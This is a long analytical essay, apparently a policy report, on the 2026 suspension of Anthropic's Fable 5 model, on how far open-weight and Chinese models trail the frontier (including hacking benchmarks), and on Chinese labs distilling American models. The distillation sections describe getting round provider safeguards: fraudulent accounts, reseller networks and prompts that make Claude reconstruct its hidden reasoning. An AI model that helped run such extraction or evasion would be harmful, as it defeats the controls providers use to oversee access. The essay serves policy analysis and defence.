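Those percentages leave out anyone who abandoned Claude, because a pull request written with GLM-5.2 would have no Claude line. The share of all these developers' pull requests that had a Claude line is a better sign of whether they left. It was 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, rose to 16.5% in the three launch days, and fell back to 6.7% during the suspension, so the developers seem to have returned to their old habits. But more than nine tenths of their pull requests had no Claude line even in normal times, and some of that work could have moved to a Chinese model without Hua seeing it.

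The study also suggests why developers might not have felt much need to leave. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the launch. The share of their pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 than when they didn't (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Merging is a crude measure of good work, since developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves in a sample that Hua checked. Still, if losing the best model had seriously disrupted their work, these figures would probably have shown some sign of it.

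Business spending shows the same pattern. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, tracks its American customers' spending. Its report *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in June, up 1.4 points from May. Only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used the platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Of those, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so most were using these platforms in addition to Claude.

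Ramp's monthly count of paying customers can miss a company that halves its spending, and a company that paid on 1 June counts for June whatever it did afterwards. A bigger problem is that the data cover only American businesses, while the order was aimed at foreigners. A bank in Frankfurt or Seoul had much more reason than one in Ohio to think another withdrawal might follow, but no comparable spending data on foreign customers have come out.

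### Investors, prices and governments

Hong Kong investors reacted most strongly. On Monday 15 June, Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48% and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). A week later they reached HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410, according to the South China Morning Post. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Shen's *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (2026), saw the rally as proof that investors had recognised the opportunity Anthropic created.

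The Fable 5 order may have affected Zhipu's share price on Monday, but its effect can't be separated from that of GLM-5.2 opening to all subscribers, because both happened after trading closed on Friday. The shares had already risen several times over since January. By the end of August they had lost nearly half their value from the June peak, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

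Z.ai's customer numbers don't settle the question either. Its Coding Plan had more than 242,000 paying developers by March, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), but there is no comparable figure for the weeks after the order. The company's interim results, filed with HKEXnews, report more than 5.8 million users of its wider model platform at the end of June, up from 4 million registered users in March, and half-year revenue of 954 million yuan. But less than three weeks of that half-year came after the order, and the business was already growing very fast.

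Z.ai removed its API discounts with GLM-5.2, but it may not have been taking advantage of Fable 5's absence. It had already raised subscription prices by 30% in February, and JPMorgan noted in June that it had doubled API prices during the year while volume kept growing. *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, Z.ai launched a coding tool called ZCode, gave new users 5 million free tokens and raised existing subscribers' quotas by 50%. Any use that Z.ai kept in July was therefore partly due to these offers.

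There is even less firm evidence of large customers changing supplier. Gordon quotes analysts who expected companies and governments to explore other models, including Chinese ones, but names no organisation that had switched to one. He reports instead that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, and that Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean company Upstage, wanted Korea to become as self-reliant as possible.

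Restrictions do not necessarily send customers to Chinese developers. A government that no longer trusts Anthropic to keep supplying its models can turn to another American company, to Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, or to its own developers. It may also build a national model on an open Chinese one, which would give Chinese developers influence but not necessarily revenue.

Anthropic fared worse in public opinion than in the spending data. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that anger at the government on Hacker News and Reddit peaked on 12 June and then faded, while distrust of Anthropic grew and had overtaken it by 2 July. Some users thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by repeatedly calling its models dangerous, and others called the limits on the returning Fable 5 a bait and switch. I would trust the spending data more, because forum users choose whether to post and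 complaining about a supplier is easy.

### Who came back in July

Customers mostly stayed with Anthropic, but many did not go back to Fable 5. In Hua's data, Fable 5 accounted for 26.9% of the early adopters' Claude-labelled pull requests from 2 to 15 July, a third of its level before the shutdown. This somewhat understates the return, because another 33.7% did not name the model, mostly due to one developer's custom footer. Excluding those, the figure is about 41%.

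The ban may explain little of the shortfall. Unusually many people tried Fable 5 during its three launch days because it was new, and it returned with a tighter filter and a usage cap. Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5 the day before Fable 5 returned.

The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose again in July, to 43.5%, but Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from the company and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp attributes Fable 5's low share to its price. GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs about half as much, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI. Sol's staged release doesn't seem to have done OpenAI lasting harm. Willison quotes a report that the company's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter, helped by the July launch.

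The share of work that went back to Fable 5 is a poor measure of lost trust, because a customer who moved to Opus 4.8 and stayed there was still paying Anthropic and may have found the cheaper model good enough. OpenRouter traffic for July could show whether Z.ai kept its new users after Fable 5 returned, but the *Quantitative Analysis* series ends on 29 June.

### A comparison that would isolate the ban

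GLM-5.2 became available to everyone at the same time, but only Fable 5 users lost a model they had been using, which would allow a fair test of the withdrawal's effect. OpenRouter can see an account's use of every supplier, so it could match accounts that used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar accounts that used only Opus 4.8, and compare how much of each group's work moved to Chinese open models.

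Suppose, with invented numbers, that the former Fable 5 accounts raised the share of their usage going to Chinese models from 20% to 30%, while the Opus accounts raised theirs from 20% to 27%. The Opus accounts kept access to their model, so their 7-point rise would reflect GLM-5.2's launch and whatever else changed that month. The other 3 points of the former Fable 5 accounts' rise would be the effect of losing Fable 5.

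Hua's study uses this design, comparing the same people before and after and including a control group, but it measures merged code and its data cover only Claude. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for suppliers.

Even that test would miss part of what critics of the order worry about. Some Opus users may have added a Chinese model as a backup in case Opus was withdrawn next. The test would count their response as part of the launch effect and underestimate the effect of the ban. Comparing foreign accounts with American ones would help, because foreign users had more reason to fear a second order. GLM-5.2's first weeks could also be compared with those of other strong Chinese models whose releases didn't coincide with a ban. If they all gained about as much, the ban probably added little.

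The case is also weaker evidence about the effects of longer or broader restrictions. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any company had built a product around it, and Forrester, a research firm, therefore expected limited direct losses. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 within minutes, and Fable 5 returned before most large organisations could have approved a new supplier. If an order removed every Claude model for six months, businesses would have no such fallback, and the small movement seen in June would be a poor guide to how they would respond.

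Slower reactions might still come, as contracts come up for renewal or governments choose which model to build their next national model on. By September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that use of open-source models was still rising among American businesses, but only a small segment of them used these models.

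## How far open and Chinese models trail, and what slower releases would change

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model on sale by 93 days on 3 December 2026. Other estimates range from a few weeks to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. Few of these estimates count models that laboratories withhold. Slower American releases would probably narrow the gap between open-weight models and the closed models available to the public, at least for a while, but would not necessarily bring open-weight developers any closer to what American laboratories have in-house.

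### Counting back from a score

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding the first closed model on sale that scored at least as high on a test as a given open-weight model, then counting the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337 on the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

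A gap measured on release day is therefore the smallest it will be until the next strong open release. Raschka gives release-day gaps of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. That puts the leading Chinese open-weight model about three months ahead of Ergo.

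The count for Ergo starts on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, and includes the 19 days when nobody could use the model. Counting from Fable 5's return on 1 July would cut Ergo's gap on 3 December from 177 days to 155.

Epoch AI, a research group, averages the gap over time instead. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three in its study of 2023 to 2025. This test is lenient, because Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resamples of its benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

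Open models also trailed by an average of eight points on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Closed models have improved faster since then. The top score rose by about 9 points from August 2025 to April 2026, then by nearly 15 more by November, when Fable 5.2 reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An eight-point gain took roughly seven months at the earlier pace and less than four at the later one. This comparison is rough because Epoch may have refitted its scale in between. Still, when the frontier accelerates, developers who stay four months behind it trail by a growing margin in ability.

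### What is in the test

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails depend heavily on who chose the tests. By DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI combined results from several subjects with a method that psychologists use for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

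p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale CAISI reports, 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

Much of that difference comes from tests the public can't see. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a well-known test. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate of eight months more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two.

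*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Curran's figure of nine months fits the private tests but is well above the gap on most public tests. Training on the test may not explain all of the difference. Every leading model now scores near 100% on some public tests, which hides any remaining gap, while many private tests are newer and harder.

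The shortest estimates came after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. On one popular index, K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3 launched, so the gap on that index was about five weeks. Raschka's estimate of 95 days for K3 uses a different index and counts to the release of the model's weights, about eleven days after the launch.

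### Hacking tests

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, an estimate often used in American policy debates. One of AISI's two kinds of test used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

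The longer gap came from The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it used only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it plans poorly over long tasks, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. Across both kinds of test, the gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025.

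CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees closely with the lower figure. It found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and had the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. So a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

Kimi K3 seems to have had the opposite profile. The two governments' joint assessment, published by NIST, did not estimate the gap in months but found large differences in skill. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that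 distillation may explain why a model so strong elsewhere was weak here.

Official scores on the same test can vary. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI alone had recorded 21.4% earlier that month, presumably with a different set-up. The agencies also switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. The public uses those models with the filters on, so the gap between what people can do with them and with GLM-5.2 may be smaller.

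By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its score about level with those of the best closed models 6–7 months earlier. In December, AISI judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which was almost five months old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

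### How much computing each model gets

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the cost of those tokens varied widely. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Extra runs help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model lacks the skill for a step the task requires.

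*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* shows how much a model's token allowance can affect its results. It measures the length of hacking task that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when researchers let it retry its failures with 10 million tokens. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger allowance was equivalent to about ten months of progress. GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months, much less than the effect of the allowance. A comparison is fair only if both models get similar allowances, and a well-funded attacker with an older open model may outperform a poorer attacker with a newer closed model.

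The table compares the main estimates. Some of the gaps are calculations from the release dates of the models that the sources matched.

| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | Five subjects, some tests private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
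| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks and networks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Almost 5 months |

A reasonable estimate for 2026 is that open and Chinese models trail the frontier by four to eight months, and by less on familiar public tests. The evidence shows no clear trend. The gap AISI measured in hacking narrowed and then held steady, while the gap Epoch measured in general capability grew slightly.

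Forecasts that extend a trend line have done badly. Dborin, in *Prediction*, calculated past gaps by the same look-back method and forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind. Mozilla measured a gap of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that open and closed models can do, and found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a single strong closed release could make that estimate wrong.

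### Models the public can't use

All the release-date estimates above, except the comparison with Mythos 5, describe the public gap. The internal gap, measured against the best models laboratories have, is at least as large because laboratories have models before they release them, but outsiders rarely know how much larger it is. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low because leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

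Claude Mythos Preview shows part of the gap between open models and those withheld from general release. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 21.4% for the open model GLM-5.2. Among the models CAISI tested, GLM-5.2 trailed the best one on sale by 19 percentage points and Mythos Preview by 36. Anthropic may have had an even stronger model.

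The withheld model matters for defence because vetted users can start work before attackers have anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind, appeared about five months after Mythos Preview. The defenders' head start runs from the day they get access to the day a comparable open model appears. Delaying the public release doesn't shorten that head start, and could lengthen it if open-weight developers need to learn from the released model.

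### What a two-month delay would do

Suppose the public gap is six months, the internal gap is seven, and a new testing rule delays every closed release by two months without slowing the laboratories' development. As in the earlier example of a four-month delay, the effect depends on how open-weight developers make progress.

If the trailing developers rely entirely on their own research, the public gap falls to four months, but the internal gap stays at seven, so they get no closer to the laboratories. If they can only copy released models, the public gap stays at six months and the internal gap grows to nine.

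Several changes to the assumptions matter:

- **A longer delay.** With an eight-month delay and independent followers, the open model appears two months before the closed one it matches, so for those two months it is the best the public can get. Followers who only copy can never overtake.
- **A delay for every model.** The public gap narrows by two months once, not by two more with each model, because each later release is late by the same two months. It would keep narrowing only if each delay also held up work on the next model.
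- **A halt in training.** If laboratories stop development for two months and followers don't, both gaps shrink by two months. This is the case in which followers really gain on the laboratories.
- **Leaks.** If followers can query a withheld model through a vetted user, or steal its weights, they can learn from it before its release. The delay then slows them less than it slows the public.

Real developers presumably do some research of their own and also learn from others. In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a model of technological catch-up in which a follower improves faster the further behind it is, because it has more to learn. Adding the follower's own research gives a simple rule:

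follower's pace = a + k × public gap

The follower's pace is measured in months of closed-model progress per month. *a* is the part that comes from its own research, and *k* measures how fast it learns from released models. A steady gap of six months requires a + 6k = 1. The table shows what happens if the public frontier stops advancing for two months and then resumes its old pace, so that every later release is two months late.

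| Where followers' initial progress comes from | Public gap when releases resume | Public gap a year later | Eventual public gap | Eventual internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own research only (a = 1) | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half from each (a = 0.5) | 4.2 months | 5.3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Released models only (a = 0) | 4.3 months | 5.8 months | 6 months | 9 months |

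Even pure copiers gain at first in this version, because they can still learn from older releases during the delay. In the simpler example above, they had nothing left to learn from those releases, so they gained nothing. The real effect is probably somewhere between the two.

The table also suggests that early measurements won't settle the argument. When releases resume, the public gap is between 4.0 and 4.3 months in every row, a difference far too small for any of the tests above to detect. Naam and Curran could see open models catch up and conclude that delay helps open models, and a year later someone else could find the gap almost back to normal. The model also assumes steady progress and a constant ability to learn from rivals, but a breakthrough by either side could easily outweigh a two-month delay.

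### Lost sales and the next model

Delay could also slow a laboratory by reducing the money it has for computing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue attracts investment. It also predicts that closed laboratories will gain from training directly on users' feedback. A laboratory gets less of this feedback while a model is off the market.

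If every model comes out two months late, each one stays on sale for as long as before because its successor is also two months late. The delay itself costs the laboratory revenue once, during the first two months, when it sells its old model in place of the new one. The loss recurs only if open models catch up sooner after each release, giving customers a cheap alternative earlier. According to the model above, that recurring loss fades if followers depend on copying and lasts if they don't.

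Suppose, using made-up figures, that a laboratory earns an extra $500 million a month for as long as no open model matches its own. If the public gap falls from six months to four, the laboratory loses $1 billion per model. If half of that would have gone into a $10 billion computing budget, the budget falls by 5%. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and at that rate 5% is about three weeks of growth, much less than the two months by which the gap shrank. A loss ten times as large would halve the budget and set the laboratory back about nine months. The size of the setback depends mainly on how much of a laboratory's income comes from being ahead of open models.

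No laboratory appears to have published an estimate of sales lost to a delayed release. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter when it released GPT-5.6 in stages, so a delay of a few weeks may be too short to show up in quarterly revenue. During a delay, a laboratory can also do research on some of the chips it would have used to serve customers, and investors may keep funding it if they expect the sales to come later.

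Chinese developers could gain some of the lost sales, but their revenue is still small. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, up from about $200 million in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025. Doubling those sums would help both companies but would close only a little of the gap with American computing power. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, and Chinese companies can't freely spend extra revenue on the best chips.

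### Racing and safety

A laboratory could also take more risks as its lead shrinks. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. In its model, several teams compete to be the first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The less safety the winner has kept, the more likely a disaster is. Having more teams, or more hostility between them, can raise the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also rise when teams know more about their own skill and that of the others.

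In this model of the race, withholding an AI system lowers the danger because it hides a laboratory's strength from its rivals. Releasing open weights raises the danger because it reveals the developer's strength and may let new teams join. But the model leaves out copying and sales, which largely determine whether a delay narrows the gap, and its teams cannot make binding agreements. Amodei's outside evaluators and OpenAI's shared capability measure would give competitors more information about each other. That would be dangerous if each competitor still chose its own level of caution, but the information would be necessary to check that they were keeping to a common limit.

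## What Chinese labs take from American models and chips

How much a delayed American release slows Chinese developers depends on what they take from American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). No published measurement settles the dispute. Chips also matter, because labs need computing power to train on the answers they collect from American models.

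### How distillation works

A developer writes or collects a set of prompts and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. In a small 2024 project, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

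The training step is ordinary next-token prediction. If the prompt is x and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where p is the probability the student gives to each token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

The original method, from 2015, gave the student more information, because the student learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders have to work from text alone, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

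The most valuable text for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers usually hide this reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

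### What the student can and can't learn

Distillation is most useful when a lab moves into a subject its model handles badly. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* uses the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A first set of answers from a frontier model gets the lab's model started, but a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows.

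In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek published a widely used method in 2024 called GRPO, which compares each attempt at a task with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that task.

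Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 64 attempts then has a 6% chance of including a success. If distilled examples raise the success rate to 5%, the chance rises to 96%. Without those examples, the lab would need groups of about 3,300 attempts to get the same chance, which takes roughly 50 times as much computing. The saving is large at the start but shrinks once the student succeeds regularly.

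*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs can do without the head start that distillation gives them. DeepSeek did so when it trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient and the results were a little odd. The paper argues that the harder problems are building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and checking the results reliably, and that labs have to solve these themselves. This may understate how much a cut-off would hurt them, because Anthropic says some distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

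### The accusations

OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic published figures for three Chinese labs later that month. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

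The last column of the table applies Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which he used for Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | See above | 34–85 billion |
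| MiniMax | More than 13 million | See above | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 290–720 billion |

The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It says it traced some requests to DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

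The US government made a much stronger claim in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies listed the American models involved but didn't estimate how much distillation improved the Chinese ones.

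Some details of the advisory are also hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they don't say so.

The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when a White House adviser made a similar accusation in July, a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between Fable 5's release on 1 July and K3's launch. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access before the launch, enough to influence the last stages of training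 but not the pre-training. Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3. Older Claude models may have had a large effect, since Moonshot could have been collecting their answers for a year.

Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September accusations as groundless, called distillation a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. Several experts also objected in July that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers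 have also built products on Chinese open models.

### How much progress distillation explains

Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had together taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. The makers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where such data would go. He concluded that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model but was probably not crucial, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible. Alibaba's later campaign was larger than the other three combined, so his estimate may understate the total effect. The number of tokens is also only a rough guide to the effect, since training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

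The timing of China's progress doesn't fit well with distillation as the main cause. On Epoch AI's general index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP's reading of the chart. The agencies trace the distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, when most of the gap had already closed. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns continued. But Chinese labs may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP warns that the index can't show how much of the Chinese models' capability came from Chinese engineering and how much was copied.

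A Chinese lab that could no longer distill American models, meaning train on their answers, would have to find other data. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that labs distill because they lack good data. American labs buy expert-written problems and solutions from specialist companies. China has no comparable industry, and researchers who tried local vendors found the quality poor. Xu thinks such an industry would develop if labs needed it, and he expects delayed or restricted American releases to cause only a temporary setback.

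A rough calculation supports Xu's view that a cut-off would hurt independent labs more than those inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. A million answers of 25,000 tokens each would cost $1.25 million at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens. The same number from Chinese experts would cost $40 million at $40 per answer (an invented figure). Alibaba could easily afford that, but it would be more than an eighth of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June. Xu also thought the large companies needed distillation much less, which is harder to believe after Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign.

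Most of these judgements come from people and companies with something at stake. Anthropic sells closed models and campaigns for chip controls. Zyphra trains on other companies' outputs, and Lambert used synthetic data to help build Olmo 3. Their technical explanations are still useful, but none of them has tested how a Chinese lab would do without American models.

### Attempts to stop it

The U.S. government has so far relied mostly on warnings and shared intelligence. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo promising to crack down on foreign companies' exploitation of American models, according to WYSU (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued that companies that depend on distillation may struggle to keep up as detection improves. American officials raised the issue with Chinese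 regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment. Xu also mentions legislative proposals in Washington. The antitrust safe harbor that American labs want from Congress would make it easier for those labs to cooperate against distillers.

The September advisory recommends that companies watch for suspicious patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil the training of a distilled model without alerting its developer. But they could also harm a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation, who would have no way of knowing why the company's model had become less reliable.

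### What each restriction would cut off

A ban on foreign access would add the least, because Anthropic already refuses to serve China. Chinese labs get around this through resellers, known as transfer stations, which spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. A wider ban would close the openly foreign accounts, but resellers could keep using accounts that appear American. The June order cut off distillers completely only because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

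A staged release is much harder to exploit, because resellers can't hide among a large number of users. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. To collect as many answers in 45 days as the Alibaba campaign did, distillers would have needed about 32,000 exchanges a day through each organisation. A dishonest employee could still leak a few thousand answers, which is as many as the Shanghai researchers used. The protection also ends once the model is public. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

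If a company withholds a model completely, distillers can get that model's answers only through a leak or theft. They can still use the company's older models, its competitors' models and any open-weight model. The advisory lists OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's teacher models. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected, and that open research projects have struggled to make good use of the strongest ones. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that distillers still want the newest model, though more than half of its traffic did not switch.

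A company could also stop selling direct access through an API and offer only finished products, such as a coding assistant. That would make answers harder to collect in bulk, but Lambert doubts that any leading lab would give up the API business.

### Chips

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts by the model being trained, and a lab can't replace those with answers from Claude. Lambert therefore expects limits on chips to slow Chinese labs far more than limits on distillation would. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one.

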